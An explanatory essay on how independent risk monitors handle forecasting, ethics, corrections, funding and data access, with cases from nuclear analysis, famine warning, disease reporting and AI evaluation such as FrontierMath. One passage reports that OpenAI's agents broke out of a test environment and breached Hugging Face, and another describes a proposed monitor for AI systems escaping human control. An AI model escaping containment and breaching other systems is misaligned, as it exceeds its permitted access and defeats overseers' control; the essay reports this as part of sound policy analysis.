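The typical alarm in the example above has a 9% chance of being real. An American analyst would have to call that "very unlikely", and a British analyst would have no phrase for it, because the British yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges to avoid false precision. A monitor can avoid both problems by publishing the number.

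ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. An analyst may have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that war is 50% likely. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and a companion directive, ICD 206, requires them to cite those sources in finished reports. If Karber had followed these rules, his slide would have read "Chinese bloggers discussing a 1995 magazine article", and few people would have taken the number seriously. ICD 203 provides for officials who hear analysts' complaints about substandard or biased work. The standards were introduced after the Iraq failure. They govern how analysts argue, so they do not stop ministers from dropping the analysts' caveats.

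Independent analysts have had much less guidance. In July 2019 the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation, and Open Nuclear Network brought together analysts, journalists and satellite firms in Boulder, Colorado. *The Gray Spectrum*, the Stanley Center's account of the workshop, reports that most participants said they regularly considered the ethics of their work but had taught themselves how to do so. The overwhelming majority knew of no resources to help them. Participants suggested a shared code of ethics, a network for peer review, and an ombudsman who could investigate malpractice across the field. They also noted that review takes time when news is breaking, that some codes are little more than branding, and that there is little evidence that codes improve conduct.

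The Stanley Center and the Ethical Journalism Network then interviewed 20 analysts and eight journalists. The Stanley Center's *Talking with Journalists and Analysts about the Ethics of Open Source* found that most interviewees settled hard cases by informally asking trusted colleagues. Many equated ethics with accuracy. Some analysts thought that responsibility passed to the journalist once they had handed over their findings, a gap that the North Korean story had exposed two years earlier. One interviewee in the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2021) feared that the public would lose all confidence in open-source analysis if analysts made too many early mistakes. This fear gives analysts a reason to be careful, but also to keep quiet about a colleague's error.

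Open Nuclear Network's *Code Of Ethics* (2020) grew out of the workshop. Its main commitments are specific:

- Analysts use only open sources, and prefer original ones.
- Colleagues review each analysis before publication, and where appropriate a "red team" tries to refute it.
- Accuracy comes before speed.
- Staff correct mistakes promptly and prominently, and release the data and methods behind quantitative work.
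- They should avoid publishing information that would escalate a conflict.

There are no penalties for being wrong in internal discussion, which should encourage people to voice doubts. The code's weaknesses are in enforcement. The director has the final say on ethical dilemmas, and staff disclose conflicts of interest to the leadership, but no one is required to make them public. The code gives governments accused by the network no right of reply and provides no outside body to hear complaints. It is presented as a guide and "not a set of rules", although the network had said at the workshop that it would tie the code to employment.

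The Berkeley Protocol (2020), from the University of California's Human Rights Center and the UN human rights office, is stricter about evidence because its users may have to satisfy a court. Investigators record where and when they found each item, preserve an unaltered copy and document who has handled it. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) lists the Protocol and *The Gray Spectrum* among ethics frameworks made for open-source researchers, which it describes as comparatively new. A monitor should copy the Protocol's record-keeping, because web pages disappear and a reviewer cannot judge an assessment without seeing what the analyst saw.

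### When true information is dangerous

Openness lets rivals catch errors, but it can also spread hazardous information. In 2016 North Korean state media published a photograph of Kim Jong Un beside a round device that the government called a nuclear warhead. Melissa Hanham, an American analyst, estimated the device's size from pictures of the room and studied its wires and surface panels. *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020) explains that Hanham was surprised by how much she could learn and kept her measurements to herself in case they helped somebody design a weapon.

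Other findings are dangerous because of how people may react. In February 2019 an analyst saw satellite evidence that an Indian air strike in Pakistan had missed its target, which India claimed to have destroyed. The analyst published nothing, for fear of raising the risk of war between two nuclear powers. Reuters published pictures of the undamaged buildings in early March, after Pakistan had released a captured Indian pilot and the crisis had eased. The analyst's silence may have been useful for those few days, but the miss could not have stayed secret for long.

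A monitor with such a finding has more choices than publication or silence.

| Option | When it helps | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The danger lies in people not knowing | Anyone can check the evidence at once |
| Delay | The danger will soon pass | Outsiders can check later, if the monitor has committed to a date |
| Redaction | One detail is dangerous and the conclusion is not | Outsiders can judge everything except the missing step |
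| Private warning | A few people can remove the danger | Only the recipients can judge, and they may prefer silence |
| Outside review of what is withheld | The public cannot safely see the evidence | Readers must trust a reviewer as well as the monitor |

Computer-security researchers often warn a company privately about a flaw in its software, then wait before publishing. Google's Project Zero normally gives the company 90 days to fix the flaw. Having a deadline matters more than how long it is, because a company that could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry.

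Redaction is difficult when some people need the withheld details. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board asked two teams of scientists to leave out of their papers the methods they had used to make bird flu spread between ferrets. Health officials in countries with bird flu had good reason to want those methods, to help them recognise dangerous mutations, but nobody had a working system for sharing them only with those officials. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full.

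Withholding also distorts a monitor's public record. One interviewee told the Stanley Center that their organisation's mission was peace and stability, not truth or newsworthiness, "so we choose not to publish some things". This may prevent a war. But if a monitor systematically withholds findings that would inflame a crisis, readers can no longer treat its silence as reassuring, and the side whose false claim it left uncorrected gains an advantage. A monitor with such a policy should announce it in advance and later publish the number of findings it has withheld.

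### Four hours over Fukushima

One of the workshop's real cases shows how the options work under pressure. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Two days later an analyst obtained a satellite picture of the reactors, which suggested to her that residents faced much more danger than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person who had it, and had four hours to decide what to do.

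Full publication would have let residents decide whether to leave, and would have put pressure on the government to protect them. It might also have sent thousands of people onto damaged roads that rescuers needed. The picture showed wrecked buildings but not how much radiation people would receive, and people reading a headline would probably have missed that distinction.

Delay would have made the warning much less useful, because the danger to residents was greatest in those first days. Redacting details would not have reduced the risk of panic, which came from the conclusion itself. The analyst instead warned privately, sending the picture to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations. This reached people with the power to act, but residents did not know the information existed, so they could not ask what those people had done with it.

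An outside reviewer could have helped only if the monitor had one on call. A reactor engineer and a radiation doctor could have told her within an hour or two what the damage implied, though even they might have been wrong. On 16 March the head of America's nuclear regulator mistakenly told Congress that a pool of spent fuel at the plant had lost all its water, and the US government advised its citizens to stay 50 miles away.

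Later evidence supports her caution. A UN scientific committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to the radiation, whereas the hurried evacuation killed dozens of elderly patients. She could not have known this on 13 March, when a much larger release was still possible, so her decision has to be judged on what she knew then.

The best course would probably have combined several options. A prepared monitor would have sent the picture to Japan's government and the International Atomic Energy Agency at once and given them perhaps 12 hours to reply, while reviewers checked the interpretation. If the authorities had neither replied nor widened the zone, the monitor would have published the picture and stated plainly that it showed damage, not radiation doses. A few months later, it would have released its record of the decision, including any replies from officials.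 The monitor would still have had to defend the half a day that residents lost.

### What a correction system needs

A monitor first needs a public log. Each forecast should appear with its date, probability, main evidence and closing date, and later with its outcome and score. The log should list factual errors separately, with the dates when the monitor learned of each one and published a correction. A misattributed source counts as an error even if the conclusion turns out to be right, but a 9% forecast for an event that never happens does not. Old versions should stay online so that readers can see what has changed without comparing photographs of slides, as Kulacki did.

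Judgements too dangerous to publish can go in the log sealed. The monitor runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a word, and publishes the code with the date. When the monitor later releases the document, anyone can run the same function to confirm that the text is the original. This would stop a monitor from inventing a correct warning after the event, but not from sealing many contradictory warnings and opening only those that turned out to be right. The outside reviewer therefore needs to see every sealed entry, and the monitor should set a date for opening each one.

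The subject of a finding should have a right of reply, as in the case of the hidden outbreak, but the monitor may have to publish first when delay would lead to deaths. The monitor should link to the reply wherever the finding appears, but it should not have to withdraw anything merely because the subject objects. The Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, for example, deserved to appear beside the evidence, but it was not a reason to remove that evidence.

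Corrections must also reach the people who relied on the mistake. Kristensen complained that readers would forget the details of the Georgetown study and remember the headlines. A monitor should therefore record who received each finding, including officials it briefed privately and journalists it gave an exclusive, and send them any correction.

Someone must also be responsible for receiving complaints. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. It had taken the date from an environmental group's report, which had taken it from a magazine. When an Indian government paper challenged the panel's view of the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chairman dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The panel expressed regret in January 2010 and adopted a formal procedure for handling alleged errors in 2011. By then its opponents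 could use the mistake to attack thousands of pages of sound work.

If the monitor rejects a complaint, an outside body should be able to hear it, see the withheld evidence, and order a correction, specifying its wording and prominence. The main complaints body for British newspapers, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, is a cautionary example. It can order corrections and fine members up to £1 million, but publishers fund it and it imposed no fines in its first ten years. A monitor's complaints body should draw its members from more than one region and from outside the small circle of analysts who depend on one another for data and advice. A monitor as small as Sentinel could hardly afford a full-time investigator, but several monitors could share one, as the workshop's proposal for an ombudsman implied.

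## Who pays: the financial record

Ombudsmen, reviewers on call and careful records all cost money, and whoever provides it gains some influence. A funder can change which questions a monitor studies, or get its analysts to alter or withdraw a conclusion. The first is much easier to document, because anyone can see that a series of reports has stopped covering a country. Outsiders usually learn of a softened conclusion only if somebody objects in public or compares drafts.

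### The famine warnings that Washington paid for

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Contractors run it, and their analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to predict hunger up to nine months ahead. Aid agencies around the world use the results, which are free.

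In December 2024 FEWS NET warned of imminent famine in northern Gaza, then withdrew the report at USAID's request. *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) reports that the American ambassador to Israel had publicly called the warning inaccurate and "irresponsible". USAID said it had pointed out discrepancies in the population figures before publication and before the ambassador spoke, and that the analysts had not resolved them.

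The analysts appear to have allowed for this problem. They forecast between 2 and 15 deaths a day from starvation and related illness. The famine threshold is two deaths a day per 10,000 people, or 2 deaths in a population of 10,000 and 15 in a population of 75,000. Estimates of how many people were still in the area began at 65,000 to 75,000, and nobody knew how many had recently fled. The report said its conclusion would hold even if only 10,000 remained.

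This is the clearest documented case of a funder changing what a monitor published. It does not show that the analysts changed their minds, and USAID may have sincerely thought the data were poor. But a critic without control of the budget would have had to publish a rebuttal instead.

A month later the incoming Trump administration froze foreign aid. Context, a news site, reported that the main contractor received a stop-work order on 27 January 2025 and that the website went offline two days later. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* says that one report was published, in May, before work gradually resumed. The State Department took over the network on 1 July, according to USGS's *Early Warning System for Food Security*. Forty years of respected work did not protect FEWS NET from the freeze, although the freeze covered almost all foreign aid and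 so is not evidence that anyone wanted to suppress a finding about famine. A cash reserve might not have helped either, because a stop-work order forbids a contractor to continue.

The interruption in 2026 was more selective. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) found that FEWS NET had stopped updating its reports on Somalia, where 6.5 million people were short of food. FEWS NET had also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular outlook published on 14 August. The Trump administration had already cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs the charity Refugees International, suspected that officials did not want their own system to document the damage.

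The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities", and promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Konyndyk's claim about motive remains unproven, but by the department's own account, the funder's policy priorities partly determine which countries the analysts monitor for famine.

### Yale's missing children project

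The State Department was more direct about its reasons for dropping Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab. The lab started in 2022 with $6 million in federal money and used satellite images and open sources to trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) credits it with exposing the scale of the deportations. In March 2025 a State Department spokesperson, quoted by the broadcaster KRDO, said the cut followed an assessment of what was "in America's interests". That is a judgement about which questions deserve public money, not about the accuracy of the lab's findings.

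When the money first stopped, the lab's researchers could no longer open their own database or obtain satellite pictures, a source told KRDO. The department later granted a six-week extension so that they could preserve evidence, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025). A monitor that accepts a government grant should therefore keep its own copy of everything it collects.

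Individual donors, many of them reached through Ukrainian-American groups, then kept the lab open. *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*, in the Yale Daily News, reported that seven months after the cut, the lab's staff expected their money to last until January but still wondered from month to month whether they would have jobs. The project's aim had also changed from documenting crimes to helping bring the children home. Nobody has shown that donors asked for this change, though many of them cared about the cause. The lab survived, and its director was still speaking publicly about the war in Sudan in 2026.

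Government money can shape a monitor's work without any such crisis. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American non-profit that investigates sanctions evasion, received about 89% of its 2021 revenue from the US government, according to *How Watchdogs are Silenced* by Poulson (2023), a harsh critic of the organisation. One State Department grant was for work related to the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act. Even if every C4ADS report is accurate, a body with that income will mostly investigate countries that Washington already regards as adversaries.

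### Readers who would not pay

The disease-reporting service ProMED had about 20,000 subscribers but very little income. In October 2022 its parent society, the International Society for Infectious Diseases, appealed for $1 million and raised $20,000, an average of $1 per subscriber. The society disclosed the result in a 2023 letter, *Important Updates to ProMED*, which described the service as "in dire financial straits".

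The letter gave two explanations. ProMED's traditional funders had switched to grants for specific projects, assuming that governments would pay the running costs. Governments and companies were also copying its data without paying. This is a common problem for anyone who gives warnings away, because people receive the warnings whether or not they help fund them.

ProMED turned off its automatic feeds, limited archive searches to the previous month and announced paid subscriptions. Its moderators' pay was already late by then. In early August 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023), 21 of the 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike and asked for the service to move to a new host. The International Society for Infectious Diseases replied in its *Statement on the Future of ProMED* that nobody had offered it an endowment or a partnership and that subscriptions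 were "the only viable path forward".

ProMED launched its new website in April 2025, and from 16 May non-paying readers could open only five full posts a month. Subscriptions offer independence because no single reader pays enough to dictate what appears, but they also limit who can read an alert like the one about Wuhan. A doctor with five posts a month has to guess from the headlines which outbreaks matter. Paying readers may also be concentrated in rich countries, which would give editors a reason to favour diseases that worry those countries. A monitor could reduce both problems by keeping new alerts free and charging institutions for archives and data feeds, but only if it could stop those institutions from copying the alerts.

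### When one foundation matters too much

Foundations can fund free alerts, but they can also stop. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons policy, announced that it would withdraw from the field. In some years it had supplied around half of the field's private funding. It had concluded that its main goal, ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, was not within reach. It made final grants to give recipients time to find other funders, but they were still looking when Russia invaded Ukraine.

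MacArthur based its decision on its own strategy, not on a wish to punish anyone for a finding, and the danger of nuclear war had little effect on the timing. The Federation of American Scientists, which MacArthur had funded alongside several other foundations, continued to publish its warhead estimates. Organisations with fewer other funders had a harder choice between shrinking and moving to other subjects.

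Work on AI risk now depends on a single funder to a similar or greater degree. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

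Epoch AI is an example of a monitor that depends heavily on one funder. Its *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more up to October 2026. The gifts with stated amounts total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Coefficient's October grant alone was $22.7 million. These figures exclude Epoch's income from paid research.

Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of giving to AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but they may well share its priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives to work on catastrophic risks, directed about 86% of its 2025 round to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That left 7% for all other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and food system collapse, and for causes such as fertility and longevity.

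In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), a philanthropy adviser recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is an anecdote, and Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest because he runs an advisory firm and a small fund. But it describes an influence that would not appear in a grant agreement. If staff drop an idea because they expect the funder to dislike it, even the funder may never know.

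Lewars proposes testing for over-concentration by asking whether another funder could take over if the main one left. By that test, a grantee that gets nearly all its money from one donor may be little protected by having eight small donors as well.

Having more funders also carries a risk, which Lewars discusses. If several funders decide separately, a harmful project needs only one of them to approve it. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad project, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one funder, 23% with five and 54% with fifteen. For the same reason, having more funders helps good projects that funders tend to overlook. If each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful monitor, the chance that all of them do falls from 50% with one funder to 3% with five. Funders who share their assessments can catch some of the harmful projects, but if they agree too closely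 they will act like a single funder again.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's best-known funding difficulty involved OpenAI. FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch created to test AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored a little over 25% on it. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test only after this announcement.

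A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned the company's support and that many of the contractors working on the problems had not known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing.
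- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

The agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically. There is no evidence that OpenAI altered a score or that Epoch adjusted a conclusion to please it. But readers were less able to judge the result, because for several weeks they did not know that one of the companies being tested owned the answers.

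The 50 reserved problems are a partial remedy. If a model scores far worse on them than on the other 250, it may have had help from the solutions. But with 50 problems, a model whose true success rate was 25% could easily score from 13% to 37% by luck, so the reserved set could expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a smaller advantage.

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, announced new rules for future benchmarks. Epoch would keep ownership of them and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the problems or by offering any company access for a fee. It would also tell all contributors about the funding and name the funders of every benchmark it released.

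Epoch has continued to take companies' money. Its funding page lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, and earlier projects for xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting such work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Having several competing clients helps, because a company would find it awkward to demand a favour that its rivals might discover. But these companies all benefit from some of the same conclusions, for example that AI will remain worth investing in. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

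### Philanthropy built on AI shares

Philanthropy and industry are becoming harder to separate because the next large donors will own parts of AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. By August, Anthropic was aiming to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, the pledges would be worth about $200 billion if the founders' stakes stayed the same.

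Estimates for the whole industry depend just as heavily on share prices. TNW cites a calculation by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion, but less than $15 billion if AI shares fell by 60%. A monitor that relied on this money could lose much of its budget in a crash, at the same time as companies short of cash might be tempted to spend less on safety. When the cryptocurrency fortune behind the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, promised grants never arrived and some recipients faced demands to return money.

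Philanthropic money already pays for some scrutiny of AI companies. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate after its agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. One of the two, Redwood Research, had received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Nobody has shown that these financial ties affected the investigation, but an outsider could reasonably want to know about them before reading the results.

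Anthropic's policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was the other organisation OpenAI called in, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its own main funder, so reporting on this concentration of funding also partly depends on Coefficient.

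Much of the new wealth will probably pass through donor-advised funds, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). A donor puts shares into such a fund, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, with no deadline. The delay makes the money hard to plan around, and the fund may be listed as the giver instead of the donor. A recipient can still name the donor, as Epoch does in its list for three gifts from such funds.

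### A $50 million proposal

Bollinger and colleagues propose that philanthropy initially supply most of the money for an international body that would watch for AI systems escaping human control. They reason that foundations can plan beyond the next election and lack the national interests that would make it awkward for a monitor to examine a country whose government funds it. The budget would be about $50 million over two to three years, or roughly $17 million to $25 million a year. That is more than fifty times what Sentinel spends, and close to the size of Epoch's October grant.

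They acknowledge this plan's weaknesses. They write that philanthropic funders "are not democratically accountable", the objection political theorists raise to philanthropic power in general. They add that donors in AI safety hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the danger, which could influence what a monitor looks for, and that foundations may change their priorities faster than voters change governments. Most of these donors are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, so analysts might neglect AI systems deployed elsewhere.

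Their main remedy is to cap the share that any one funder or region may contribute, and to give someone the power to enforce the cap. They note that money from other regions could also bring pressure, for example from Chinese technology firms, European industrial policy or foundations close to Gulf governments. Governments would contribute through existing international arrangements, so that no single country controlled the money.

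Bollinger and colleagues are as suspicious of company money that passes through a donor-advised fund or another foundation as they are of direct payments. They would accept computing power, access to models and seconded staff from AI companies, but only under written agreements that keep the companies out of decisions about what to study and publish. Computing power is especially sensitive because a monitor could not credibly assess a company if it needed that company's machines to do so.

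The rule on company money is sensible but would exclude many of the most likely donors. The plan relies on philanthropists who already care about advanced AI, and much of their future wealth will come from AI shares. A strict monitor would have to decide whether a gift from a former Anthropic engineer counts as company money, and whether it still does after the engineer has sold their shares. Selling removes the donor's direct interest in the company's success, so a monitor could reasonably accept cash from former employees while refusing shares and any gift from current executives.

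### Caps and endowments

A monitor that spends $20 million a year and allows no funder to provide more than 20% needs at least five funders. With exactly five, each must give $4 million. If one leaves and the others give the same amount, each provides 25% of the remaining $16 million and breaks the rule. Four funders cannot meet a 20% cap, whatever amounts they give. Eight equal funders would be safer because three could leave without putting any of the others over the limit, although the budget would fall to $12.5 million.

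A cap can also prevent a monitor from growing. Epoch's listed donors other than Coefficient gave about $2.2 million in total. Under a 20% cap, Coefficient could have given only about $0.55 million, and Epoch would have had less than $3 million in gifts instead of $50 million. A new monitor might therefore start with one dominant donor and publish a schedule for reducing its share, perhaps to 50% after three years and 20% after six. The cap should count related donors together. Epoch, for example, lists Jaan Tallinn separately from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although he is the fund's main donor.

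An endowment would give a monitor more security. To spend $20 million a year while drawing 4%, it would need $500 million. A few very rich donors could provide that, since Coefficient expects to give away four times that amount in 2026. A monitor that saved $20 million a year would need 25 years to build the endowment itself, ignoring investment returns. Investing the proposed $50 million instead of spending it would provide only $2 million a year. The trustees would have to avoid holding many AI shares, or the monitor would profit from the companies it watched.

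Each arrangement trades independence against speed in a different way.

| Source of money | Effect on independence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| One large donor | Little protection from that donor | Work can start after one decision |
| Eight donors under a 20% cap | No single donor can close the monitor | Separate applications may take many months |
| Several governments through an international body | No single government controls the budget | Contributions wait for national budgets and negotiations |
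| Subscriptions | No single reader has much power | Income grows slowly, and some readers miss alerts |
| Paid work for companies | Less reliance on donors, more on clients | Money comes quickly, but contracts take up analysts' time |
| Endowment | Nobody can cut the income after an unwelcome finding | Raising it takes years, but spending it needs no outside approval |

The main advantage of an endowment is that donors cannot withdraw the money to punish unwelcome findings, but this also means they cannot punish careless work. An endowed monitor would therefore need an especially strong outside complaints body. Fixed grants of five to seven years, which donors could decline to renew, are a reasonable compromise.

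### What a monitor should disclose

Donor privacy is sometimes defensible, particularly when donors could face retaliation from a government. But a monitor that hides large gifts cannot ask readers to trust its independence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, received $1 million in cryptocurrency in 2019. It would not tell Poulson whether the gift came from the chairman of the firm behind that currency, who had long sat on the group's board. Its director said that the group protects its donors' privacy. Without an answer, readers could not tell whether the group had a conflict of interest.

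A monitor should publish the name, amount, date and purpose of every substantial gift or contract, even when it cannot fully describe the work. It should refuse contracts that let the payer decide when to reveal the relationship, a rule that would have excluded the original FrontierMath agreement. For gifts that arrive through an intermediary, it should name the person who recommended the grant and any AI company in which that person holds a large stake.

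Financial disclosure would not reveal whether a funder had changed a finding. To make such changes visible, the monitor should save a dated draft before any funder sees it and later publish the funder's comments and the analysts' replies. If FEWS NET had done this in December 2024, readers could have compared USAID's objections to the population figures with the analysts' calculations. The monitor's published list of rejected questions should also mark which ones funders declined to support, although the list would omit questions that staff were afraid to propose.

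## Access to data and exposure to the law

A monitor with secure funding still depends on whoever holds the evidence it needs. A satellite company can stop selling images, and an AI company can refuse to let outsiders test a model. A government can also prosecute analysts who worked mainly from public sources.

### Open, semi-open and closed data

Anyone can use open data without asking permission. Outsiders can use semi-open data on terms that its owner sets and can change. Closed data stays with its holder unless the holder volunteers it, an insider leaks it or the law requires its release. Commercial satellite images are semi-open because the company can refuse to sell them, though analysts class them as open-source intelligence since anyone may lawfully buy them.

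| Danger | Open | Semi-open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Defence budgets, treaty declarations, public earthquake records | High-resolution satellite pictures | Numbers of loaded missiles, alert orders, leaders' intentions |
| Pandemic | Health notices, press reports, published studies | Virus genomes in databases with terms of use | Patient records, laboratory accident logs, secret weapons work |
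| Loss of control over AI | Published research, downloadable models, building permits for data centres | Unreleased models that outsiders test under contract, social media posts in bulk | Developers' and cloud companies' records of what their systems did |

Most of the facts that would settle an argument are in the right-hand column. Satellite pictures showed China's new silos, for example, but not how many held missiles.

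Semi-open data can also disappear after outside analysts take an interest in it. In early 2023 Chinese researchers uploaded genetic sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan to GISAID, a database whose users must accept its rules. The French biologist Florence Débarre noticed the sequences, and she and her colleagues found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the Covid-19 virus, in samples that had tested positive for it. The sequences disappeared from the database after the group contacted the Chinese team. GISAID accused the group of breaking its rules and temporarily cut off some members' access.

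The share of relevant data that is closed to outsiders is probably largest for AI. Bollinger and colleagues found that many of the most revealing records belong to developers, cloud providers and companies that sell access to models. The cloud providers and access sellers generally do not monitor AI risks, and the people who could recognise a warning sign often do not have access to the records that would show it. They recommend formal data-sharing arrangements between these companies and independent monitors, with government AI safety institutes acting as intermediaries for the most sensitive records.

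### Satellite pictures in wartime

The US Commerce Department licenses private imaging satellites and can order their operators to limit what they photograph or sell when national security requires it. Specialists call this shutter control. The government has often preferred to pay operators instead. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of Afghanistan, which kept them from everyone else without a formal order.

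In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a programme that distributes commercial satellite images the government has paid for. It did so because of a diplomatic dispute, which included a public quarrel between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and not because of how Ukraine had used the images. The supplier, Maxar, kept serving its other customers, and Ukraine regained access within about a week, after accepting an American ceasefire proposal.

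The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran affected ordinary buyers too. In March the satellite firm Planet Labs began delaying its pictures of the Middle East by 14 days, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 April that the company would now withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request. The policy covered pictures taken since 9 March. In an email to customers, quoted by The Free Press Journal, Planet said the government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily".

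The analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs point out in a New York Times opinion article that these companies find it hard to refuse a request from the US government because the government is their largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises the article. Vantor, as Maxar's imagery business is now called, had imposed restrictions even earlier and attributed them to its own policies.

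American officials had a serious reason for the request, since they suspected Iran of using commercial satellite pictures to choose targets. But the restricted areas also included Gaza and southern Lebanon. Early in the war, pictures had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026) describes how the restrictions left newsrooms with far fewer pictures to check reports, such as an early one that a strike had hit an Iranian school.

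*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post got round the restrictions. The newspaper worked out the locations of 128 satellite pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. It documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Sentinel-2 shows little smaller than ten metres across, but its images are detailed enough to check whether a large building is gone. The method could not correct for Iran's choice of pictures, since Iran had no reason to publish pictures of its misses.

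Planet reopened access to about 250,000 pictures in July, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). Access was still partial in late November, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that companies were still limiting pictures of the Middle East. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, the restrictions hurt journalists and aid groups more than they hurt Iran.

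Buying from companies in several countries gives a monitor partial protection. Kelevitch reports that European export controls also delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman in July after an American diplomatic request. A monitor should also keep its own archive and announce when it can no longer see a place. Otherwise readers may take its silence to mean that nothing is happening there.

### Social media and the European right of access

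Several monitors search social media for early signs of trouble, and this has become harder. In February 2023 Twitter, now X, announced that it would end free access to the software interface that let researchers collect posts in bulk. Some of the new paid packages reportedly cost $42,000 a month, which is more than Sentinel's budget of about $25,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Academics and non-profits can apply to use its replacement, but most newsrooms cannot.

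The EU has gone furthest in turning such access into a right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask for data already public on the platform. Vetted researchers can also request internal data, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. National regulators decide on the applications, and most go to Ireland's regulator because the largest platforms have their European headquarters there.

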